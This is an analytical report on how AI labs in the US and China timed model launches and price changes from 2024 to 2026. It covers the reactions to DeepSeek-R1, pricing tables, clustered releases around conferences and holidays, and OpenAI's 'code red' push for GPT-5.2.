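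### OpenAI shows more of its models' reasoning

OpenAI's clearest response to R1 was to show users more of o3's reasoning, rather than to launch a model. Its reasoning models had given users only a high-level overview of how they reached an answer. OpenAI hid the rest to stop rivals from using it, according to TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek let users read R1's reasoning as the model produced it.

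On 31 January, Altman and several colleagues answered questions on Reddit. When a user asked whether OpenAI would reveal its models' full reasoning, Altman said it would soon show a much more detailed version and added, "credit to r1 for updating us" (quoted on the blog of the headset maker VIVE). A week later, OpenAI let o3-mini's users see more of the model's reasoning (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI's o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*).

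Altman publicly named the competitor, and OpenAI made the change within days. R1 had also made it less useful to keep o1's reasoning secret, because a rival with R1 had less need to copy it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on 27 January that people could use R1's published weights to turn any other sufficiently powerful model into a reasoner, as Silicon UK reported.

### Anthropic's response

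Anthropic first responded with an argument about government policy. Two days after the market fell, Amodei published an essay arguing that DeepSeek's achievement was roughly what one should have expected, and that it strengthened the case for limiting exports of advanced chips to China.

Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold each year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier for "a few $10M's", so he reasoned that an equally good model should by then cost three or four times less. He also judged V3 to be worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, by an amount equivalent to a further twofold difference in cost. A model of V3's quality could therefore cost about eight times less than the older American models and still be on trend. Amodei accepted DeepSeek's reported training cost of about $6 million for the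 sake of argument and called it on trend "at best".

Whether DeepSeek was ahead of the trend depends largely on the fourfold rate, which was Amodei's own estimate. In 2020 his team published a figure of about 1.68-fold a year for improvements in algorithms alone. At that slower rate, with the same allowance for quality, one would expect V3 to cost only about 3.4 times less, and DeepSeek would look well ahead of the trend. Amodei thought that progress had sped up since 2020 and noted that the old figure left out better hardware. He was also comparing training costs, while customers compared list prices, where the gap between R1 and o1 was much larger.

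In his argument about chips, Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of them and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected American companies to have those chips. He feared that if China could get them too, it would put more of its talent and money into military uses and might take a lasting lead. Without them, he thought, China would be behind the United States and its allies, at least for a time.

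R1 seemed to weaken the case for export controls, because a Chinese company had built a strong model despite them. Amodei answered that DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, some legal to export and some that had probably arrived before a ban. He argued that smugglers might move tens of thousands of chips but could hardly hide millions.

Anthropic would benefit from export controls that kept a competitor from buying chips, and Amodei anticipated this objection by writing that the controls were not a way to "duck the competition". He had already argued for the controls a few weeks before R1's launch. He discussed them again later in an interview with ChinaTalk, which also covered how readily DeepSeek generated information about biological weapons. Export controls give a lab with a shrinking lead an alternative to launching sooner, because they slow its competitor.

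### Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.5 and o3

Anthropic launched its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 24 February. Users could have it answer at once or reason at length first, and they could read the reasoning. Anthropic had not published a planned release date, so it is unclear whether the model came early. But in his January essay, Amodei listed Anthropic among the companies that had already used reinforcement learning to greatly improve results in mathematics and coding, so the work was clearly under way before the market fall. R1 might have shifted the launch by a few weeks or influenced the choice to display the reasoning, which Anthropic said would build trust and help researchers.

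OpenAI launched GPT-4.5, a large model without the extra reasoning stage, three days later. Altman had announced on 12 February that it would be the company's next model. It would be an odd response to R1 because it was slow and extremely expensive, and OpenAI was so short of chips that it offered the model first to its $200-a-month subscribers and to developers. xAI had also launched Grok 3 by then, so if OpenAI hurried GPT-4.5, DeepSeek was only one of several possible reasons.

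The full version of o3 came out later than planned, although BGR had guessed that it was one of the releases Altman promised to "pull up". In December, OpenAI planned to launch it shortly after o3-mini. In the Reddit session, Altman said it was "more than a few weeks" but less than a few months away, according to Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*. On 12 February he cancelled the separate launch and said that o3 would become part of GPT-5, a system that would combine OpenAI's different kinds of model.

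On 4 April, Altman reversed the plan to fold o3 into GPT-5. OpenAI would release o3 separately, along with a smaller model called o4-mini, and GPT-5 would follow a few months later. Altman said that combining everything had been harder than expected, that OpenAI could now make GPT-5 much better than planned, and that it wanted enough computing capacity to meet demand. These reasons are believable, but they explain the delay to GPT-5 better than the decision to release o3 in the meantime. Google had launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong reasoning model, ten days before the reversal. Without o3, OpenAI would have had no comparable model on general sale for months, though it never said that this influenced its decision.

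### What became cheaper?

Many people expected a price war after R1. In the first months, American labs lowered prices almost entirely by launching cheaper models rather than by cutting the prices of models they already sold.

| Date in 2025 | Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | DeepSeek-R1 | $0.55 | $2.19 | New model |
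| 31 January | OpenAI o3-mini | $1.10 | $4.40 | New model, cheaper than o1-mini |
| 5 February | Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.10 | $0.40 | New model |
| 24 February | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $3 | $15 | New model at its predecessor's price |
| 27 February | GPT-4.5 | $75 | $150 | New model, 30 times GPT-4o's input price |
| 16 April | OpenAI o3 | $10 | $40 | New model, a third cheaper than o1 |
| 10 June | OpenAI o3 | $2 | $8 | Cut to an existing model |

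Of these, the price of o3-mini is the most likely to have been influenced by DeepSeek. OpenAI had charged $3 and $12 for o1-mini, which o3-mini replaced, according to *Reasoning in High Gear*, so o3-mini was 63 per cent cheaper. It was still twice as expensive as R1. OpenAI had always intended o3-mini to be economical, but it could have chosen the exact price at any time before the launch. It left the price of o1 at $15 and $60.

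#### List prices in the eight weeks after R1

The best evidence on price cuts to existing models comes from Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. They collected weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to models from nearly every major lab at list price. They hoped to use DeepSeek's launch as a natural experiment. If its low prices had forced competitors to cut theirs, the prices of the most expensive models should have fallen the most.

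Prices barely moved after R1's release. Zhang and colleagues compared each model's price in the eight weeks from 20 January to 16 March 2025 with its price at other times. For each 2.7-fold gap between a model's earlier price and that of DeepSeek's V3, the price shifted by about 3 per cent. At that rate, the price of a model that had cost twenty times as much as V3 would have shifted by less than a tenth. When they repeated the comparison for other eight-week windows, the shift after R1 was not unusual.

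Yet AI was getting cheaper quickly. Zhang and colleagues estimated how a model's price depended on its capability, speed and other features, then tracked how the price of the same features changed over time. This quality-adjusted price fell by 71 per cent a year between February 2024 and October 2026.

The fall came from new models. Prices for the same models, followed from week to week, fell by an average of 14 per cent a year. When the economists gave the most-used models more weight, those prices rose by about 11 per cent a year, partly because Google and DeepSeek each raised the low introductory price of a popular model.

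The 71 per cent figure covers more than two and a half years, so it does not measure the effect of R1, but it gives a rough standard for judging o3-mini. OpenAI had launched o1-mini less than five months earlier, and over that period the average trend would make equal performance about 38 per cent cheaper. OpenAI priced o3-mini 63 per cent below o1-mini, a steeper cut than the trend, even though o3-mini was the better model. But individual models vary a great deal around the trend, and OpenAI might have priced o3-mini the same way without R1.

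Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggests one reason more labs didn't cut the prices of their existing models. It earned more than 80 per cent of developers' spending on OpenRouter in early 2025, and Anthropic never changed its price. It lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while rivals were also releasing comparable models. Developers on OpenRouter can switch models by changing one line of text, so they are among the most price-sensitive customers a lab has. If they were still paying full price a month after R1, Anthropic had little reason to discount a model it was about to replace.

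The figures leave out discounts that large customers negotiate privately. They also leave out consumer chatbots, where people did get some existing technology for less. Thurrott noted that Microsoft had begun to offer o1 free in its Copilot assistant while OpenAI still charged for it. Microsoft did this two days after the market fall, which suggests it may have been reacting to R1, but it could have been preparing the change before then.

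#### The o3 price cut

On 10 June 2025, OpenAI cut o3's list price by 80 per cent. The company said it had made the software that runs o3 more efficient and that the model itself was unchanged. ARC Prize retested o3 and found no difference in performance, so OpenAI had not substituted a weaker model.

Greater efficiency explains how OpenAI could afford the cut, but not why it passed so much of the saving on to customers. By June, o3 was competing with Gemini 2.5 Pro, for which Google charged developers $1.25 and $10 for prompts of ordinary length. OpenAI's new price of $2 and $8 was close to Google's and still more than three times R1's. The cut also came 20 weeks after R1, so it was at least as likely to be aimed at Google as at DeepSeek. OpenAI may also have wanted a wider price gap between o3 and the more expensive o3-pro, which it launched the same day.

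### From the "wrong side of history" to gpt-oss

Altman made his two best-known concessions about DeepSeek in the Reddit session of 31 January. He said OpenAI would still produce better models but have "less of a lead" than in previous years. Asked about publishing weights and research, he said he personally thought OpenAI had been on the "wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025), he added that not everyone at the company agreed and that changing the strategy was not its highest priority.

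Both remarks were awkward for a company trying to raise money on the strength of its lead, which makes them easier to believe. But Altman did not promise to publish anything until 31 March, when he announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight language model in the coming months, its first since GPT-2 in 2019.

*Why OpenAI caved to open-source on the same day* (Goldman, 2025) reports explanations from people in the industry for OpenAI's move to open source, beyond the obvious one, DeepSeek. Naveen Rao of Databricks, a data company, did not see the decision as mainly a reaction to DeepSeek. He said a bank might refuse to send customer data to an outside cloud, and a factory might need AI in machines with no internet connection. OpenAI could not sell to either while it kept all its models on its own servers. Rowan Curran, an analyst at Forrester, made a similar point about customers who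 wanted one supplier for everything from the cloud to a laptop.

Meta, an American rival, was another possible target. It was about to release the fourth generation of Llama, its family of open-weight models. Llama's licence restricted services with more than 700 million monthly users, and Altman mocked that restriction in a public post on the day he announced OpenAI's plan.

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August, after postponing them during the summer. Their Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) rates the larger model close to o4-mini, the company's small reasoning model from April. The release also let Amazon and other cloud companies besides Microsoft offer OpenAI models for the first time, as Axios' *OpenAI's new models reshape the race with China* (2025) noted.

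This time Altman gave China as a reason. He told reporters that without OpenAI's models the world would have been "mostly built on Chinese open source models", and that this "loomed large" in the decision but was not the only factor, according to NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sounds alarm on China's next gen AI advances*. The explanation was politically convenient, since the Trump administration had called for stronger American open models in its AI Action Plan a few weeks earlier. It is also consistent with what Altman had said in January, before the plan existed.

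NDTV named DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi K2 as the models that had influenced him. Moonshot launched K2 in July, more than three months after OpenAI promised an open-weight model, so K2 can only have strengthened a decision OpenAI had already made. R1 came early enough to have prompted that decision, but OpenAI took two months after R1 to announce the plan and another four to carry it out.

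## How did Chinese labs time their releases and price cuts?

In May 2024, several Chinese labs cut prices within days of one another in response to a DeepSeek model. When DeepSeek later released R1, American labs mostly left the prices of their existing models unchanged.

### The price war of May 2024

On 6 May 2024, DeepSeek launched V2, an open-weight model that cost developers 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens. Baidu was then charging 120 yuan for output from a version of Ernie 4.0, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*. Over the next 16 days, five other companies announced lower prices.

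| Date in May 2024 | Company | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | DeepSeek | V2 launched at 1 yuan for input and 2 for output |
| 11 | Zhipu, a Beijing start-up | GLM-3-Turbo cut from 5 yuan to 1 |
| 15 | ByteDance | Doubao Pro priced at 0.8 yuan |
| 21 | Alibaba | Qwen-Long cut from 20 yuan to 0.5 |
| 21, four hours later | Baidu | Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite made free for businesses |
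| 22 | iFlytek, a speech technology company | Spark cut to 21 yuan for input |

The advertised discounts are hard to compare. Lim (2024), in *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up*, reported ByteDance's claim that Doubao Pro was 99 per cent cheaper than the industry average, which doesn't mean ByteDance cut its own price by 99 per cent. Alibaba cut the prices of nine existing models by up to 97 per cent, while Baidu made only two of its lighter models free. The start-up 01.AI refused to cut prices and kept charging 20 yuan for its newest model.

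Alibaba and Baidu probably cut their prices in response to rivals. Alibaba set Qwen-Long's price just below the one ByteDance had announced six days earlier, and Baidu followed Alibaba the same day. But Liu Weiguang, who ran Alibaba's public cloud business, said the aim was to speed up the use of AI in China, according to China Daily. Chinese cloud companies had also been fighting a price war for months (BusinessLIVE, 2024), and a cheap model can bring in customers for other cloud services. Alibaba might therefore have cut its prices at some point anyway, but competition probably influenced the timing and size of the cuts.

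In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company had "accidentally" become a catfish, meaning a newcomer that stirs up an industry. He said DeepSeek had set its prices by working out its costs and adding a small margin, and that the reaction surprised him. Its costs had fallen because V2 used a new design for attention, the part of a model that relates each word to the others. The new design needed only 5 to 13 per cent as much memory as the usual one.

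Liang thought ByteDance was the first company to really follow DeepSeek's price cut, because Zhipu had lowered the price of only an entry-level product. He had not expected larger companies to follow, since he believed their costs were much higher and they would have to sell at a loss.

He had an interest in presenting DeepSeek as a research lab that wasn't trying to take anyone's customers. But KrASIA's figures also suggest that V2's price covered its costs. They put the gross margin at over 70 per cent when DeepSeek's servers were fully busy, which is much more than "small", though servers are rarely that busy. DeepSeek could therefore have set the same price without considering its rivals. It is harder to believe that Alibaba did so, because it undercut ByteDance within a week.

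### January 2025

On 20 January 2025, Moonshot launched its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 just over an hour after DeepSeek launched R1, according to Zheng, in *Chinese AI Firms Debut New LLMs to Rival OpenAI's Powerful O1*. Moonshot also published a technical report on the model's training, its first. Because the report was already written, k1.5 must have been nearly ready. Moonshot may have rushed the release when R1 appeared, or the two companies may have chosen the same day independently.

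ByteDance launched Doubao 1.5 Pro two days after DeepSeek released R1. It charged 2 yuan per million output tokens for one version and 9 yuan for a more powerful one, while R1 cost 16 yuan (Mo and Goh, 2025, *TikTok owner ByteDance, DeepSeek lead Chinese push in AI reasoning*). ByteDance could have changed its prices after seeing R1's, but it had also undercut DeepSeek the previous May, so it may have planned low prices all along. It also compared the new model's results on a mathematics test with those of OpenAI's o1.

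The case that Alibaba was reacting to DeepSeek is stronger. It released Qwen2.5-Max on Wednesday 29 January, the first day of the Lunar New Year, when most people in China are at home with their families. In the Reuters report *Alibaba releases AI model it claims surpasses DeepSeek-V3*, Baptista called the timing "unusual" and read it as a sign of pressure from DeepSeek. Alibaba named DeepSeek-V3 among the models it said it had beaten. It had also released another model, Qwen2.5-VL, that Monday, so it had already had a chance to show new work before the holiday.

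Reuters inferred the pressure from the release date and cited nobody at Alibaba. The inference is still stronger than most based on dates, because a company free to choose would probably have avoided that day. But R1 can only have affected when the model was released, not the model itself.

### The rest of 2025

Baidu is the clearest case of a Chinese lab acting ahead of schedule, because it had published its original date. On 13 February it said that its chatbot, Ernie Bot, would become free on 1 April. It made the chatbot free on 16 March, 16 days early, when it launched two models, Ernie 4.5 and the reasoning model X1 (Fortune, 2025).

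Baidu's reason for moving the date is less clear. CNN (2025) noted that the February announcement came hours after Altman promised free access to GPT-5, but OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, so its plans did not immediately threaten Baidu there. Chinese competitors were a more pressing concern because chatbots from ByteDance and Moonshot had overtaken Baidu's in popularity, and DeepSeek's was free. Baidu also compared X1 directly with DeepSeek's reasoning model and said X1's input price was half as high, according to Yicai's *China's Baidu Launches Free Version of Ernie Bot*.

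In February Baidu also promised to publish Ernie's weights from 30 June. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had long argued publicly that closed models were the only viable path, as RTHK's *Baidu to make latest Ernie AI model open-source* (2025) noted. The reversal is therefore fairly good evidence that DeepSeek changed Baidu's strategy.

DeepSeek's own discounts that month were mainly meant to manage demand rather than to compete with rivals. From 26 February, it charged half price for V3 and a quarter of the usual price for R1 between 12:30 and 8:30 a.m. Beijing time. BNN Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Slashes Off-Peak Prices to Balance Out AI Demand* (2025) reported that the company was struggling with surges in demand and wanted to spread out the load. The discount hours covered most of the working day in New York, so American developers benefited more than Chinese developers.

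Alibaba launched Qwen3, a family of eight open-weight models, on 29 April. The Star's *Alibaba unveils Qwen3 AI models that it says outperform DeepSeek R1* (2025) noted that Baidu had introduced two models days before and that people expected DeepSeek to release R2 soon. But Willison's *Qwen 3 offers a case study* found that Alibaba had worked with the makers of almost all the popular tools for running models so that Qwen3 would work on the first day. One tool, llama.cpp, had added support three weeks earlier. The launch was therefore not a response to Baidu, though Alibaba could still have adjusted the exact day.

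Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July. DeepSeek updated its existing V3 and R1 models in March, May, August, September and December. On 29 September it launched V3.2-Exp and cut its prices for developers by more than half. DeepSeek (2026) said the model used a new form of attention that made long texts cheaper to process. Lower costs are enough to explain the price cut, as with V2.

### Holidays and American launches

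Like Google I/O, the Lunar New Year is easy to plan around because everyone knows the date years ahead. In 2026 it fell on 17 February. Zhipu, MiniMax, iFlytek and ByteDance all released models during the week before, and Alibaba released Qwen3.5 on the eve of the holiday (Desmarais, 2026, *These are China's new AI models that have just been released*). According to a Gulf Times report, many companies expected DeepSeek to launch V4 and hoped to take attention from it, or at least to avoid being caught off guard as they had been a year earlier. V4 did not come out until April. If the report is right, these companies were responding to a launch they only expected, as OpenAI had with Anthropic's chatbot in 2022.

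The holiday is also a good time to win users. The Information reported that ByteDance was giving away cash and 100,000 prizes, including robots and electric cars, to people who used Doubao. Alibaba had spent 3 billion yuan on coupons the week before. A company that spends so much to attract chatbot users will want its best model ready for them, so launches would cluster before the holiday even if the labs ignored one another.

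The January 2025 launches are harder to explain. Lim (2025), in *DeepSeek isn't China's only new AI model*, mentioned the New Year holiday as one possible reason but reported that analysts saw "coordinated psyops" against American announcements, including Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centres. The earliest releases can't have been responses to Stargate, because Donald Trump presented it on 21 January, the day after R1 and Kimi k1.5 came out and about a week after MiniMax launched its new models. Deepika Giri, who led AI research for Asia at the market research firm IDC, told Lim it was hard to say whether the companies had timed their releases for the New Year.

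DeepSeek's release dates only weakly support the holiday theory. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists 20 new or updated models between May 2024 and October 2026. Four came out in the ten days before one of China's three long holidays (Lunar New Year, Labour Day on 1 May and National Day on 1 October), compared with the one or two expected by chance. With a seven-day window, the count falls to two, compared with about one expected by chance. R1 is among the four, which may be why the pattern seems stronger than it is.

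R1 also came out three days after Altman said that o3-mini was a couple of weeks away. DeepSeek was about to claim that it had matched o1, and the claim would have sounded less impressive once OpenAI had released a newer model. DeepSeek therefore had a motive to launch quickly, but nobody there has confirmed that this was the reason for the timing.

### Open weights, low prices and scarce chips

Before DeepSeek released R1, most Chinese companies kept their models closed, according to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"*. Open weights change what a lab gains by launching first, because a rival with enough chips can run the new model itself. By late February 2025, Tencent and the American search company Perplexity were using DeepSeek's models. Baidu built R1 into its search engine while selling a competing model. A year later, Zhipu used DeepSeek's new attention mechanism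 in GLM-5.

So a Chinese lab that falls behind can adopt a rival's open-weight model immediately and launch its own later, an option Google did not have when GPT-4o came out. The lab that published the weights also loses some control over the price, since other companies can host the model and set their own prices. Liang didn't seem to mind. He told his interviewer that a closed model's advantage was temporary, and that publishing research earned DeepSeek respect and helped it attract talented staff.

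Chinese labs set low prices partly to enter the market, since developers who already used GPT or Claude needed a reason to try a less familiar model. The labs often advertised their prices as a fraction of a competitor's. Baidu, for instance, said Ernie 4.5 cost 1 per cent as much as GPT-4.5. American labs also cut prices, but in 2025 they usually did so to keep existing customers.

A shortage of chips limited how freely Chinese labs could time releases and cut prices. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but bans on shipments of advanced chips. The shortage can also delay a model, so a lab may have to launch when it can, whatever its rivals are doing. While training the successor to V3, DeepSeek reportedly tried chips from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, found them inadequate and used Nvidia's for at least part of the work, according to IEEE ComSoc's *China's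 open source AI models to capture a larger share* (2026). Low prices also attract users whom the lab then needs chips to serve, as DeepSeek found in February 2025.

### From DeepSeek-V4 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 around noon in Beijing on 24 April 2026, within hours of OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5. Liu (2026), in *China's DeepSeek Unveils New AI Model Just Hours After OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Release*, took this as a sign of how fast the competition was moving, but cited no one who said that DeepSeek had waited for OpenAI. DeepSeek had also worked closely with Huawei before the release so that Huawei's chips could run V4 from the first day, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek Drops Cheaper V4 AI as Huawei Jumps In*. Working with a partner makes it harder to change a release date at a few hours' notice, though it is still possible if everything is ready.

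DeepSeek cut and then raised its prices that year. V4-Pro, the larger version, cost $3.48 per million output tokens at launch, when Anthropic and OpenAI were charging about $25 to $30. By August the price was $0.87. *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026) reports that DeepSeek then raised it to $3.96 at busy times and half that at other times. The new peak price was more than four times the previous price, but only 14 per cent above the launch price.

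DeepSeek said it wanted to allocate its resources more reasonably. That is believable, because it had warned in April that it had too few advanced chips to handle many V4-Pro requests. It had also expected prices to fall later in the year, when new Huawei systems became available. Rai gave another possible reason, that DeepSeek had to think about profits because it was raising money and preparing to go public. Neither explanation involves a rival's launch. In September DeepSeek lowered its prices again when it released V4.1-Flash, a small model.

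OpenAI, an American lab, made the more aggressive price cut that summer. According to its *Changelog* (2026), it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent on 30 July. DeepSeek released the finished version of V4-Flash the next day, and Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 earlier that month. The cut may have been a response to Chinese competition, but OpenAI gave no reason when it announced it.

Moonshot launched its next big release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October, more than two weeks after the National Day break, so it doesn't fit the holiday pattern. Competition at home was probably a stronger influence. Zhipu and DeepSeek had been gaining on K3 in the rankings, according to *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026). DeepSeek had also updated V4.1-Flash six days before the launch. K3.1 Pro was a further-trained version of K3 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro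 flirts with open weights leadership*), so Moonshot had some freedom to decide when it was finished.

At launch, Moonshot said it would publish the model's weights 12 days later, on 4 November. Until then, developers could get the model only through Moonshot, and competitors knew the date in advance.

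## Why did launches crowd together from May to December 2025?

Three times between May and December 2025, American labs released several major products within a few days of one another. Conferences determined most of the May launch dates, and OpenAI's own plans explain much of the crowding in August. But in November and December, OpenAI probably changed a launch date because of Google.

| Date in 2025 | Company | Product or news | Who could use it that day |
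|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May | OpenAI | Codex, a programming agent | ChatGPT Pro, Business and Enterprise customers |
| 20–21 May | Google | I/O conference | Varied by product |
| 21 May | OpenAI | Purchase of io, a hardware start-up | Nobody |
| 22 May | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | The public |
| 5 August | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | Paying users and developers |
| 5 August | OpenAI | gpt-oss | Anyone able to run it |
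| 5 August | Google | Genie 3, which generates virtual worlds | A small group of researchers and creators |
| 7 August | OpenAI | GPT-5 | The public |
| 12 November | OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | Paying subscribers first |
| 17 November | xAI | Grok 4.1 | The public |
| 18 November | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | The public |
| 19 November | OpenAI | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model | Paying users of Codex |
| 24 November | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Paying users and developers |
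| 11 December | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | Paying subscribers and developers |

### May: conference season

On 11 February, Google announced the dates of I/O in a post titled *Save the date* (2025). Engadget's *Google I/O 2025 kicks off on May 20* (2025) reported that Microsoft's Build conference would begin the day before I/O. On 3 April, Anthropic (2025) announced that it would hold its first developer conference, Code with Claude, on 22 May.

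Anthropic already knew Google's dates when it committed, seven weeks ahead, to holding its first conference the day after I/O. It may have chosen that day on purpose, or it may simply have been avoiding a clash. The conference probably served as a deadline for Claude 4, since Anthropic would have wanted a new model to show there. Willison (2025), in *Live blog*, noted that at 9.33 in the morning Amodei told the audience Anthropic was releasing both Claude 4 models "as of exactly this moment".

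OpenAI had no conference that month, so it was freer to choose its dates. It added GPT-4.1, a model popular with programmers, to ChatGPT, and launched Codex two days later, on the Friday before I/O. BGR suggested that these releases might persuade developers to use OpenAI's tools instead of what Google was about to announce. Google and Anthropic also wanted to win over developers. Google had just updated Gemini 2.5 Pro for coding, and in *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) Anthropic called Opus 4 the best coding model in the world.

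But Codex would have been a modest way to upstage Google. It launched as a research preview, and subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan had to wait until 3 June, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025). BGR did not think the launch compared with OpenAI's GPT-4o event the year before, and wondered whether the company's development schedule left any room for launches purely for marketing.

#### I/O and io

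On 21 May, the second day of Google's conference, OpenAI announced that it was buying io, a start-up co-founded by Jony Ive, Apple's former head of design, for about $6.5 billion. The Verge's *I/O versus io* reported that Google employees had been nervous before the conference about whether Altman would try to upstage them again. The article called the purchase "delightfully petty" sabotage of Google's search results, since "io" and "I/O" are almost identical, and said it quickly drew attention away from a strong showing by Google.

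The name is poor evidence of a plot, because The Verge had heard that it stood for "input output" and that the founders had chosen it some time before. The deal was not sudden either. Altman and Ive (2025) wrote in *A letter from Sam & Jony* that they had begun working together two years earlier, and The Information had already reported that they were discussing a purchase.

The day OpenAI chose to announce its purchase of io is more suspicious. Siegler, in *OpenAI & IO*, noted that OpenAI had prepared a ten-minute film and briefed newspapers that agreed not to publish before a set time. OpenAI must therefore have picked the date before seeing Google's keynote, but it had known the dates of I/O since February. Siegler thought that an announcement on the opening day would have confused people because the names io and I/O are so similar, and that the second day was "the next best thing". He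 was guessing, and he already expected this sort of move from Altman. Still, a company can announce a purchase on almost any day once both sides have agreed, and OpenAI picked one of the two days that month when Google most wanted attention. Of the events in May, the io announcement is the most likely to have been aimed at a rival, though it was not a model launch.

### August: OpenAI's busy week

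Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all announced new models on 5 August. OpenAI's was gpt-oss, and it launched GPT-5 two days later, so it accounted for two of the four launches in this cluster. Altman said on the 5th that a big upgrade would follow later that week, so OpenAI had clearly planned the two releases as a pair. Releasing gpt-oss first made sense, because an open-weight model about as good as o4-mini would have attracted less interest after GPT-5.

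Both products were also late. OpenAI had postponed gpt-oss, and by May BGR was describing GPT-5's planned summer launch as already delayed. A lab running behind on two projects may finish them at about the same time even if no competitor influences its schedule.

Google only previewed Genie 3, and the few people who could try it were not choosing between it and a chatbot. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic timed Claude Opus 4.1 to precede GPT-5. Press reports in late July had said that GPT-5 would arrive in August, so Anthropic had a week or more of warning, and it had a good reason to release a coding model first. Opus 4.1 was a small improvement on a model only 75 days old. Anthropic said at the launch that it planned much larger improvements in the coming weeks, which suggests that it didn't want to wait for them before releasing this one. This fits an attempt to get ahead of GPT-5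 and a decision to release smaller updates more often equally well. No insider has publicly said which it was.

### November: the launches around Gemini 3

Labs were already launching new models in quick succession when Google released Gemini 3. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.1 six days earlier, and xAI had launched Grok 4.1 the day before. S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) nevertheless credited Gemini 3 with starting a "flurry" of new models, first Claude Opus 4.5 and then GPT-5.2.

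Those two models could have been launched to preempt Gemini 3, which Google had said in October would come out before the end of the year. xAI in particular seems to have had some choice of date. It said it had been quietly trying early versions of Grok 4.1 on a share of its users from 1 to 14 November, so it had a working model more than two weeks before the launch. But it is also normal for a company to finish a trial on a Friday and launch the following Monday.

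OpenAI launched GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a day after Gemini 3, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 five days after that. The public evidence does not show whether either lab changed its launch date because of Google. S&P Global wrote that Opus 4.5 helped Anthropic regain the lead on some important coding tests, so Anthropic had a reason to move quickly once it saw Google's results.

### GPT-5.2 and the "code red"

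GPT-5.2 is the best documented launch of the year, because a leaked memo, anonymous sources and named executives all bear on its date.

On 1 December, thirteen days after Gemini 3 came out, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported, citing a person familiar with the memo, that he had called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT. He told staff to delay other projects, including advertising and AI agents. According to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), he wanted to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks.

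OpenAI's finances were at stake as well as its place in the rankings. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, noted that the company was counting on raising another $100 billion and needed subscription revenue to keep growing. ChatGPT had 800 million users a week, but Gemini had reached 650 million a month by October, and Google had put Gemini 3 into much of its product range on launch day. Altman had warned staff in an earlier memo to expect "rough vibes".

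In the code red memo, Altman also promised a new reasoning model for the following week and said it beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal tests, according to Goldman's account of The Information's report. OpenAI must therefore have had a model good enough to test by 1 December, and it had already chosen the launch week.

#### The report of an earlier date

Later that week, Tom Warren of The Verge reported that OpenAI would launch GPT-5.2 on Tuesday 9 December. People familiar with OpenAI's plans told him the model was the company's first response to Gemini 3. Warren also reported that OpenAI had planned to release it later in December but moved the launch up because of competition from Google.

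OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on Thursday 11 December, two days after Warren's date. The small gap suggests that the sources knew OpenAI's schedule, but it doesn't prove that they were right about the original plan, which couldn't be checked against events. Warren's report is still stronger than most accounts of a hurried launch because it came out before the launch and gave both the old plan and the new one.

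Garner wrote in *When Speed Beats Perfection* that some employees had reportedly argued that GPT-5.2 needed more time, and that OpenAI overruled them. If so, the launch would resemble that of GPT-4o, when Murati refused to move the date for the safety staff. But Garner was relaying other people's reporting, and staff commonly ask for more time before a launch. Keegan was also summarising another source, the Wall Street Journal, in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*, so that article is not independent evidence that OpenAI hurried.

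#### What OpenAI's executives said

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer and business products, gave a different account on launch day. According to *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025), she said the code red had been useful but was not the reason OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 that week. She said the company had been building the model for many months. In Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025), executives also said that it would be wrong to see the model as a response to Gemini 3, and that OpenAI always had several models in development. Simo also denied that the company had rushed.

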